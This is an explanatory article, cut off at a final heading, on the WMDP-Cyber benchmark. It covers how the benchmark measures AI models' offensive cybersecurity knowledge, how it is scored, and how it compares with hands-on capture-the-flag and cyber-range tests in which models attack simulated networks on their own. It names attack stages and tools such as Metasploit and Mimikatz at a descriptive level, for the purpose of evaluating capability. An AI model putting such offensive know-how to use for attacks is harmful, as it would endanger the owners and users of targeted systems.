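# WMDP-Cyber: testing what AI models know about cyberattacks

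## What WMDP-Cyber contains and how it is scored

WMDP-Cyber is a public set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about offensive computer security, which covers how attackers find weaknesses in software, break into machines and keep control of them afterwards. Researchers use the questions to estimate how much large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know about the subject. The set is the largest part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a fixed test that anyone can run on any model. WMDP also has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

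### Origin and versions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers, released WMDP in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners.

Governments and the large AI companies were already testing models for dangerous capabilities when Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li and colleagues objected that these tests were private, so outside researchers could not use them to work on reducing the danger, and that each test covered only a few specific routes to misuse. They also wanted a common way to measure unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

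The danger is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine and the usual hacking software. Measuring uplift directly is slow and expensive because someone has to recruit people, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary tools, and see who gets further into a target system. WMDP-Cyber instead measures knowledge as a proxy, which is a substitute that is easier or safer to measure than the quantity of interest. The reasoning is that a model cannot give an attacker information that the model lacks.

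The test has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. The March 2024 release had 4,157 questions across the three subjects and came with an unlearning method called CUT. The project's change notes, mirrored on the software index Ecosyste.ms, list two updates. On 8 March the team fixed a fault in how WMDP-Cyber shuffled its answer choices. On 23 April it fixed formatting and character-encoding errors throughout, and dropped some cyber questions whose length made it hard to run the test in fixed-size batches. It also dropped some biology questions that had too little to do with misuse, and simplified CUT into a method called RMU.

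That left 3,668 questions. Li and colleagues presented this version at a machine learning conference in July 2024 and kept it when they revised the paper in November 2026. Every figure below comes from this version. Copies of the paper from March 2024 have the older counts and scores. Researchers still use the later version. For example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, tests its method on the same cyber questions.

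### The stages of an attack

Li and colleagues organised the cyber questions around a kill chain, which describes a cyberattack as successive stages, from gathering information to acting inside the target. The term comes from a 2011 report by Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, who split an intrusion into seven steps to help defenders find places to interrupt it. WMDP-Cyber's scheme also draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The scheme has only four stages and combines much of what the 2011 report separates. For example, it includes delivering the malicious code under exploitation.

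Reconnaissance comes first. The attacker collects information about the target and looks for a way in.

In the next stage, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, the attacker finds a flaw in the target's software and writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Li and colleagues divided the questions on this stage into four groups. Assembly review covers assembly code, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions, which analysts often have to work from when the source code is unavailable. Function review covers single functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Packet dissection covers taking apart packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The fourth group contains the remaining questions.

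During exploitation, the attacker launches the exploit to deliver a payload, which might be a hidden implant, a rootkit (software that conceals an intruder's presence deep in the system), or something that crashes the machine. The questions on this stage cover common exploitation frameworks such as Metasploit, a toolkit that packages known exploits for reuse.

Post-exploitation means keeping control of the machine unnoticed, often through a covert channel to a server the attacker runs. Li and colleagues drew these questions from tools such as Cobalt Strike, which manages machines already under an intruder's control, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. Professional security testers also use these tools, with their clients' permission.

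A further 271 questions test background knowledge and belong to no stage. The whole test divides as follows.

| Category | Questions | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 13.6% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1.0% |
| Weaponization: assembly review | 283* | 14.2% |
| Weaponization: function review | 300 | 15.1% |
| Weaponization: packet dissection | 298 | 15.0% |
| Weaponization: other | 361 | 18.2% |
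| Exploitation | 272 | 13.7% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9.2% |
| Total | 1,987 | 100% |

*The total less the other seven counts.

Weaponization and vulnerability discovery therefore make up 62.5% of the test. This imbalance is deliberate. Li and colleagues argued that a model might help a lot at this stage, because searching for flaws largely involves working through large amounts of unstructured material, which language models are good at. This stage is also often the hardest part of an attack. Finding a flaw in a high-value target and writing a working exploit for it takes considerable skill and sometimes years. But once someone has packaged the exploit into a framework, people with far less skill can use it.

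This is a sensible reason to write many questions on weaponization, but it makes the total score harder to interpret. A model that knew every answer outside weaponization and guessed at random within it would score about 53%, while a model that knew every weaponization answer and guessed at the rest would score about 72%. The first model might be more useful to a beginner with a ready-made exploit, and the second to an expert looking for a new flaw. Reconnaissance has little effect on the total, because its twenty questions together can change it by only one percentage point.

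### Writing and screening the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on what an attacker would need to know at each of the stages above. Two experts then checked every question for quality.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could become a study guide for attackers, so the question writers avoided the most dangerous material. The Center for AI Safety sorts knowledge into three levels, coloured green, yellow and red. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, and red is hazardous knowledge that would help an attacker. WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge, which is close to red knowledge or a component of it. The benchmark therefore uses yellow knowledge as a proxy for red knowledge, which is itself a proxy for how much a model would help an attacker.

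Li and colleagues then asked subject experts to flag any question they individually judged sensitive, and removed every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry. Two more experts checked each question in those subjects specifically for sensitive content, but the cyber questions did not get this extra check. Before release, outside lawyers helped check the whole set against American export controls on military technology and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

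*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a paper about attackers who get round a model's safeguards, includes a WMDP-Cyber question that gives an idea of the test's level. The question is about SpyNote, a family of malicious Android apps that give an outsider remote control of a phone. The model must choose which of the listed actions SpyNote can perform, which someone cleaning an infected phone would also want to know.

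The prompt, the text that the model receives, has the same layout for every question. It starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject. The question and four options labelled A to D follow, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". Exactly one option is correct. The test is called zero-shot because the model sees no worked examples.

### From answers to a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. To score WMDP-Cyber, a program compares only the logits for A, B, C and D right after "Answer:" and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

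The program compares only the logits of the four answer letters, so the model cannot decline to answer. Even if the most probable continuation were the start of a refusal, the program would still record the letter with the highest logit. This suits a test of a model's knowledge, as opposed to its tendency to refuse. The model also cannot write out its reasoning before answering, which probably matters more for a question about a block of assembly code than for one about the name of a tool.

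Scores can shift with small changes in prompt wording, so Li and colleagues ran the open models through one standard program, the LM Evaluation Harness. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by hand with the same prompt.

Other testers read the answer differently. In the *WMDP* test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model has to write out "ANSWER:" and a letter, and the score is accuracy. A model that refuses or ignores the required format gets no credit. The same model can therefore get different scores under the two methods, so a published score means little unless the method is stated.

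### Guessing and sampling error

With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of the questions right. This 25% is the chance level, and it makes raw scores look better than they are. The usual correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives

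*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 44.0%. Subtracting 25 leaves 19 points out of a possible 75, or about 25%. The table applies the same correction to all four models that Li and colleagues tested. These results are from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable than any of the four.

| Model (2024 results) | WMDP-Cyber score | Corrected for guessing |
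|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 25% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 55.3% | 40% |

So GPT-4 answered more than half the questions correctly, but only about two in five without guessing. The test was hard for its time. GPT-4 scored much higher on the computer security questions in MMLU, a general multiple-choice knowledge test (84.5%), and on WMDP's own biology questions (82.2%).

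The corrected figure is still an estimate, because the formula treats every answer as either known or a random guess among four options, and real models rarely fit that pattern. A model that can always rule out two wrong options but can never choose between the remaining two would score 50%, which the formula turns into 33%, although the model cannot identify a single correct answer outright. The formula also assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Many models favour a particular letter when guessing, and if that letter is correct more often than the others, a model can score above 25% by guessing alone. This is why the March 2024 repair to the shuffling of answers mattered.

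Scores also vary by chance. For a model that guesses, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from 25%) is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / *n*, where *n* is the number of questions. On the whole test this is about 1 percentage point, so a score of 28% is three standard errors above chance and unlikely to be luck. Near 50% the standard error is slightly larger, at 1.1 points. The 11-point gap between Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 is much too large to be due to the particular questions included, but the 2.3-point gap between Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B could be, at least if the errors in the two scores are independent.

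Scores for single categories are less certain. The standard error at chance level is about 3 percentage points on the 182 post-exploitation questions, which is tolerable, but about 10 points on the 20 reconnaissance questions, where each question is worth 5 points. A model that guessed at random would score at least 40% on reconnaissance (8 or more correct answers) about one time in ten.

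## The case for measuring knowledge

### Why a low score means more than a high one

Li and colleagues justify the test by arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need from it. A high score doesn't show that a model would be useful to an attacker, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack.

In this inference, knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. A model also needs other abilities, such as planning, which multiple-choice questions barely test.

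Memorisation adds to the asymmetry. Li and colleagues warn that a model that has only memorised facts may do as well on a question as one that understands them. Their concern was mainly biology, but the cyber questions have been public since March 2024, and newer models may have trained on them. Both effects raise scores, so they weaken a high score as evidence far more than a low one.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

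To stand in for the hazardous knowledge that they kept out, the question writers chose its precursors, neighbours and components.

A precursor is something a person has to learn first. Li and colleagues' example in computer security is reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions without its source code. It comes before the search for new flaws, which comes before something like an attack on a power grid. A neighbour is a less dangerous topic close to a dangerous one. Their example is from chemistry, where questions about obtaining or making substances vary widely in how hazardous they are, and they chose questions near the boundary.

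A cyberweapon needs a payload (the code that does the damage), a trigger mechanism that sets the payload off, and an infection mechanism that gets it onto the target's machines. A person who lacks any one of these components does not have a working weapon, so a model that knows less about them should be less dangerous. Some components also have innocent uses. For instance, scheduling a program to start at a set time is routine system administration. WMDP-Cyber therefore focuses on components that are mainly offensive.

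The one-way inference works well for precursors and components, because an attacker needs them. It is weaker for neighbours, where the link is only a correlation and a model could know little about the neighbouring topic but still know the dangerous one.

The argument from components also has a weakness, because attackers can get components from different places. Suppose a test divided its questions evenly among payloads, triggers and infection. A model that knew everything about infection and guessed at the rest would score only 50%, but it would give an attacker who already had a finished payload and trigger everything else they needed.

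### Cheap enough to run on every model

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, but running the cyber part takes only about two thousand short prompts and a program to compare the answers. This ease of use matters because there are so many models to test. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a conference talk for MITRE, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) counted 804,000 public language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and argued that testing on this scale needs a repeatable, automated process. Nobody could run a trial with human participants for each of those models.

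A question set can also cover many topics. A test in which a model tries to break into one prepared system follows one route, and Li and colleagues point out that failing on a few routes does not show that a model is safe on the others. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon's testers used public question sets for breadth, covering types of software flaw, secure programming and the analysis of network traffic. They paired these with forty capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. They could run both offline.

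WMDP-Cyber is well designed compared with other security benchmarks. Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025), in *MEQA*, rated nine of them on up to 44 quality criteria, such as whether other people can reproduce the results. WMDP-Cyber averaged 3.5 out of 5, just behind HarmBench-Cyber at 3.6. Most of the nine scored poorly on trying different prompt wordings and reporting statistical uncertainty. The ratings measure how well the benchmarks were built, not whether a high score on any of them predicts success in an attack.

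Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP as a screening test. A model that scored above some threshold, which they did not specify, would go on to fuller evaluation, for example by experts who try to get dangerous help out of it. This suits the one-way inference, because a screening test mainly has to avoid missing dangerous models. If it flags a harmless model, the only consequence is some further testing.

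AI developers already use thresholds in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The companies specify the level of cyber capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. WMDP-Cyber measures knowledge, so a model's score would be only one rough sign that it was near that level.

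A screening test is useful only if some models score below its threshold. A threshold low enough to flag GPT-4 in 2024 would now probably flag every leading model, and those models need fuller testing whatever their score. Screening is probably more useful for the many smaller public models that nobody would otherwise test.

### When the model only gives advice

The argument for measuring knowledge is strongest when a person carries out the attack and the model only answers questions. Li and colleagues expect that attackers may use models this way, as "knowledge engines". The attacker would ask how something works and do the rest, so the model would contribute mostly information.

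Li and colleagues argue that knowledge matters in biology even though equipment and materials are also obstacles. They say that these obstacles may shrink, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. The objection that something other than knowledge holds attackers back seems weaker in computer security, where an attacker needs a computer and some software but no laboratory. Expertise has been a large part of the barrier. MITRE researchers quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* wrote that offensive operations have often required "highly educated computer operators" and teams from several disciplines.

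Some evidence suggests that models can fill gaps in a person's knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that some competitors with little security expertise but extensive AI experience achieved high scores. This evidence is fairly weak because it depends on how competitors rated themselves. Eight of the ten top scorers had attended at most two earlier competitions, but nearly all of them claimed at least intermediate security knowledge, so they were newer to competitions than to security.

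In a controlled trial for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers gave half the participants access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and gave the other half no AI. At every skill level, the models generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three whole attacks. This fits the view that a knowledgeable adviser is not enough to get someone through an attack, though it does not prove that the models were no help.

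Giving good advice also takes more than knowing facts. According to *CyScenarioBench*, a test from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security, guiding an unskilled person through a complete attack uses the same multi-step abilities as conducting one with little human help. So the argument from advice is strongest for an attacker who asks separate questions and can combine the answers.

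Fewer attackers may now need to work this way. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves. They found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. Measuring an agent's knowledge misses much of what it contributes when it does the work itself.

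### How a model could score low and still help

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show before using poor test results as evidence that a model cannot help attackers. The tasks must be good enough proxies that if a model fails them, the danger is of no concern. The pass mark must reflect what attackers can already do without the model. The testers must also have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, which can mean giving it tools and training it further when the concern is skilled attackers. The paper uses capture-the-flag tasks as proxies, but the same conditions apply to a set of questions, and WMDP-Cyber alone does not meet them.

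WMDP-Cyber tests what a model knows without tools, but the same model with a web browser could look up much of what it lacks. An attacker could find that information too, so the model might add little to an ordinary search. Goemans and colleagues build this comparison into their pass mark by asking how well people with only internet search would do. A model could still help, because it may know better what to search for and can explain what it finds. Also, if public information gives no uplift, then much of the knowledge behind a high score gives none either, since anyone can read the manuals for tools such as Metasploit. Li and colleagues suggest that future tests include questions whose answers are hard to find by searching.

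A model might also work the answer out. A good programmer can often tell what an unfamiliar piece of malicious code does by reading it, and a capable model may be able to do the same if it can reason at length. Ordinary models, however, seldom combine strong reasoning with a low score. *Safetywashing* (2024), which shares several authors with the WMDP paper, compared safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability across many models. It reversed the WMDP scores so that higher meant safer, and the reversed cyber scores had a correlation of −86.0% with general capability. This means that more capable models tend to get more of the cyber questions right.

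In ordinary models, a low score usually goes with limited general ability, which supports the one-way inference. The score also adds less information than it seems to, because general capability already predicts much of it. The link between score and ability offers little reassurance about a model that has gone through unlearning, because developers deliberately lower its score while trying to keep its general ability intact. Such a model may still be able to reason its way to the knowledge it has lost.

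Finally, a model might know things that the questions do not cover, such as the sensitive material that the writers left out or attack techniques newer than the 2024 questions. An average score can also hide expertise in one area. A model that knew every answer on post-exploitation and guessed at everything else would score only about 32%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety" after unlearning. Their main evidence on knowledge that the benchmark misses comes from an experiment with questions that they kept private.

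### The 122 withheld questions

While building the test, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information, then used them as a private test of especially hazardous knowledge. If the public questions are a good proxy for that knowledge, a model should score about the same on both sets, and removing the knowledge behind the public questions should lower both scores.

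Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on public and private questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Its score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones both times. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model tested in two states. With 122 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so scores that look similar could actually differ by several points. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that models with lower WMDP scores "are less capable for malicious use". That claim goes further than the experiment, which compared one set of questions with another and did not involve trying to use the model for anything malicious.

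The private questions were all about biology, so the result does not validate WMDP-Cyber. Li and colleagues report no equivalent test for the cyber questions. A similar result seems plausible for the questions on reading code, since that skill is much the same whatever the program does. It is less clear for questions about particular tools, because knowing one tool does not imply knowing another.

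*Safetywashing* provides the closest later evidence on WMDP-Cyber, but it correlates the scores with general capability, not with success in attacks. A proper check would compare models with similar general capability but different WMDP-Cyber scores to see whether the lower-scoring ones give attackers less help.

### Other tests of offensive knowledge

Most multiple-choice security tests cover general or defensive knowledge. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes several of them. SecEval covers nine areas with more than 2,000 questions, which its makers generated with GPT-4 from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. CTI-MCQ covers threat intelligence, including who the attackers are, how they work, and how to detect and stop them. A good assistant for defenders could also get a high score on either test.

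The test most similar to WMDP-Cyber is the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), which MITRE researchers built as part of the OCCULT testing framework. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted tests that were rigorous and repeatable but easy enough for security experts to contribute to. They also wanted to move beyond all-or-nothing exercises, such as capture-the-flag tasks, and to tie results to realistic attacks. TACTL covers models used as knowledge assistants by human attackers, so its makers also rely on the argument that a model can help attackers by advising them.

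TACTL's questions follow an attack scenario, and one early scenario covered all fourteen tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Details such as usernames and network addresses change between runs, so a model cannot simply memorise the answers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that multiple-choice tests are easy to score and run at scale, but that it is hard to write questions that both resist memorisation and reflect real attacks. Changing the details only partly solves this problem, because a model can still memorise the method and apply it to new names.

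In February 2025, Kouremetis and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, was the first to answer more than 90% of the TACTL questions correctly. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* gives the model's scores as 100% on a 30-question version and 91.8% on a 183-question version. On the longer version, models averaged below 50% on two techniques for obtaining passwords, a weakness that a total score would hide. Under the one-way inference, DeepSeek-R1's result means lack of knowledge is no longer a good reason to think the model safe. The result doesn't show whether the model could carry out an attack, and the MITRE team also built a simulated network in which models have to act.

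## The case for hands-on tests

Someone who knows what every tool in Metasploit does may still fail to break into a machine. The exploit may crash, or the target may run a different version of the software than the attacker expected. The attacker then has to work out what went wrong and try something else. In a hands-on test, a model has to carry out security tasks on real or simulated systems. People who favour these tests argue that uplift depends largely on this kind of troubleshooting and that four-choice questions leave it out.

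### What an attack takes besides knowledge

Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the phases of a complete test: reconnaissance, scanning for flaws, exploitation, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine), lateral movement (getting from one machine to another) and reporting. Each phase depends on what the tester found earlier. For example, a password from one machine may open another, but only if the tester keeps it and realises where it might work.

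One of the 81 papers in the survey introduces PentestEval, which splits penetration testing into 346 tasks, each belonging to a single stage. Models averaged 0.41 out of 1 and did worst at the decision-making stage. WMDP-Cyber doesn't test such decisions, because a wrong answer to one question has no effect on the next.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that four-choice questions can miss dangers that appear only in end-to-end tests, and that a fixed set of questions cannot keep up with new threats. They devoted so much of the test to weaponization because they had in mind models with tools and room for long inputs, but the test provides no tools and leaves out some of the longest questions. It covers some exploit writing, but only tasks that Li and colleagues call "very simple", and the model still only picks one of four answers.

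### Choosing an answer and solving a task

Competitors in capture-the-flag contests often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to turn 1,084 of these write-ups into a knowledge test called CTFKnow. It has 1,996 questions, each with a four-choice version and a version without the options. They gave both versions to five models, all from 2024 or earlier.

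| Model | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |

Guessing explains little of the drop, since GPT-4o's score of 87.8% is still about 84% after the usual correction for guessing. Multiple-choice scores also didn't show large differences between models. Llama-3-70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Turbo when it could choose an answer, but 15 points lower when it had to produce one.

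Strict marking accounts for some of the gap. The model that graded the open answers accepted an answer only if it would work unchanged. Some of the wrong options, which GPT-4 wrote, may also have been easy to rule out.

Ji and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo attempt the 100 real challenges in a collection called InterCode-CTF. With an ordinary command line, it solved 39. This figure is not directly comparable with the model's 86% on the four-choice questions, because the questions and challenges come from different collections. The model never identified the weakness in 52 of the challenges. It failed to exploit the weakness in only nine of the other 48, so its main problem was probably recognizing which piece of its knowledge applied.

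Logs from earlier experiments show more practical failures. Models could not install libraries their scripts needed or debug scripts they had written. In one challenge, a model correctly identified that it had to factorise a large number, but it ran out of time trying to compute the factors, which it could have looked up in an online database.

Leading models have since become much better at applying their knowledge. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, succeeds at them 73% of the time. CTFKnow shows that a model can have knowledge without being able to apply it, but not how large that gap is in today's models.

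### Both kinds of score for the same models

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has published WMDP-Cyber scores alongside hands-on results for several models. Its hands-on test in 2025 was Cybench, a set of forty capture-the-flag tasks. The model has tools such as code execution and gets no guidance on the intermediate steps. xAI switched off its safeguards for these tests.

| Model | Date of model card | WMDP-Cyber | Hands-on attack tests |
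|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 79% | Cybench 43% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 84% | Cybench 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | Cybench 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 83.2%* | CyberGym 80.4% (79.0%*), CVE-Bench 35.2%* |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.1% | CyberGym 79.7%, CVE-Bench 39.8% |

*From the Grok 4.6 card.

The version of Grok 4.1 in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) scored 5 points higher than Grok 4 on WMDP-Cyber. That is about four standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its Cybench score was 4 points lower, a difference of fewer than two tasks. Cybench has only forty tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 8 points. The result therefore shows no measurable hands-on gain or decline, though a small gain could easily have gone undetected. Even Grok 4.20's 14-point lead over Grok 4.1 on Cybench is only about 1.3 standard errors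 of the difference, if the errors in the two scores are independent.

xAI treated knowledge of biology and knowledge of computer security differently when it judged the risks. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), high scores on biology tests, which included WMDP's biology questions, were a reason to add filters that block dangerous requests. For cyber risks, xAI considered its ordinary refusal policy sufficient, because models were still "significantly weaker in end-to-end hacking capabilities than human professionals". So the hands-on evidence decided the matter, even though Grok 4 had scored 79% on WMDP-Cyber.

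xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) cites only Cybench in its judgement of cyber risk. xAI reasoned that the model did not exceed the best existing models on that test, and so did not substantially increase the risk. This is a weak argument about uplift, because a comparison between models does not show how much any of them would help an attacker who otherwise had only ordinary tools.

By July 2026, xAI had replaced Cybench with CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives WMDP scores for biology and chemistry but none for cybersecurity. The cyber score returned a month later in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), but in the section on biology and chemistry, apart from the discussion of cyber capabilities.

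In a second comparison, from the Grok 4.6 card, the WMDP-Cyber score rose by 6.9 points from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, more than six standard errors. The CyberGym score rose by 0.7 points. The CVE-Bench score rose by 4.6 points, but He and colleagues describe that benchmark as forty real flaws in web applications, so the gain is equivalent to fewer than two extra flaws. The clearest gain was in defensive work, where the score on an internal test of fixing security problems in a codebase rose from 49.4% to 58.7%.

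In both comparisons, the knowledge score rose clearly but the attack tests showed no clear gain. Two comparisons from one developer are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a model scoring a few points higher on WMDP-Cyber is better at carrying out attacks.

The ranking of the models by score is also odd. Grok 4.5 scored about 8 points below the older Grok 4.20 on WMDP-Cyber, although xAI called Grok 4.5 its most intelligent model yet. The newer model may have known less about attacks, or xAI may have run the test differently.

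### Attacks on whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. A real attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts days or weeks. To simulate such attacks more closely, the AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines and services with security flaws. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out the rest of the attack alone.

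One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

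The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

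Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the newer model's record at 12 out of 12, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result therefore shows what the model can do in an unmonitored, simulated network. It does not show that a user of the public version could break into a well-defended company.

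### What a nearly saturated test could have shown

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. WMDP-Cyber is nearly saturated, with Grok 4.20 at 91% and Grok 4.6 at 90.1%. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also scored about 90%, they would appear equally knowledgeable, even though GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did. Even a perfect score would put GPT-6 Astra only about ten points ahead.

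*Safetywashing* found that WMDP-Cyber scores were closely linked to general ability, which limited what a rising score could show even before saturation. Ji and colleagues saw a similar link in CTFKnow, though with only five models. That evidence comes from older models, and the link may be weaker among current ones because their scores have so little room to vary.

Hands-on tests saturate as well. The AI Security Institute has a separate set of shorter security tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert twelve hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest CyberGym score in xAI's August comparison, at 83.6%, yet it never solved Zero Energy, so results on single flaws also didn't predict what a model would do on a whole network. But testers can make a hands-on target harder in ways that resemble real defences.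 Harder questions would still not test whether a model can carry out a long attack.

Hands-on results are also easier to relate to an attacker's work. The institute can estimate, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its tests. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A WMDP-Cyber score can't be converted into hours of expert work in this way.

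### What hands-on tests miss

Li and colleagues also objected that hands-on tests involved a lot of manual work. Running a test can now be cheap, as the $50 attack on Zero Energy shows, but designing a realistic network still takes experts. Coverage also remains narrow. Twelve successes in twelve attempts on one network are strong evidence about that network, but much weaker evidence about others.

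Results also depend heavily on the tools testers supply, so a test with only a basic setup can seriously underestimate a model. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo better security tools, an interactive command line and searchable relevant knowledge. On the same 100 challenges, these aids raised the number it solved from 39 to 73. Without the searchable knowledge it solved 59, and with the knowledge but only the basic tools it solved 61. On a harder set of 200 challenges, the full set of aids raised the number solved from 8 to 18.

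Scores also depend on how much computing a model can use. The AI Security Institute limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Published scores for the same model on the same test can also differ. xAI's July 2026 card gives GPT-5.5 a CyberGym score of 73.7%, while its August card gives 81.8%.

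Failure on a hands-on test is weaker evidence than success, because a model that fails may have lacked a tool or run out of tokens. A model that completes an attack has shown that it can, at least on that system. On WMDP-Cyber, low scores are more informative than high ones, so the two kinds of test can partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

Success can also mislead. He and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. They cite CTFusion, which found 71 cases of models relying on memorised material, and a 29% drop in success once these were removed. In PACEbench, a 2025 test, every AI agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. Current agents may do better, but the result shows how much tests on undefended targets can overstate a model's ability.

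### A model alone and a person with help

Most hands-on tests measure what a model can do alone, while uplift also includes what a person can do with its help. A model that completes an attack alone could greatly help an unskilled attacker who gets access to it without safeguards. But an attacker might still benefit from a model that fails alone. Some of the failures in the capture-the-flag logs came from missing software libraries, which a person with modest technical skill could install in a few minutes, allowing the model to continue.

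People can also fail to benefit from a capable model because they ask the wrong questions, trust a wrong answer or give up. Measuring these effects requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

RAND's controlled trial made this comparison for whole attacks, and access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference. A WMDP-Cyber score could not have predicted this, because it doesn't measure how people use a model. The trial's result may not hold for newer models. Its participants had to carry out attacks themselves with help from 2025 models, while GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a whole simulated network on its own.

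## Removing offensive knowledge from models

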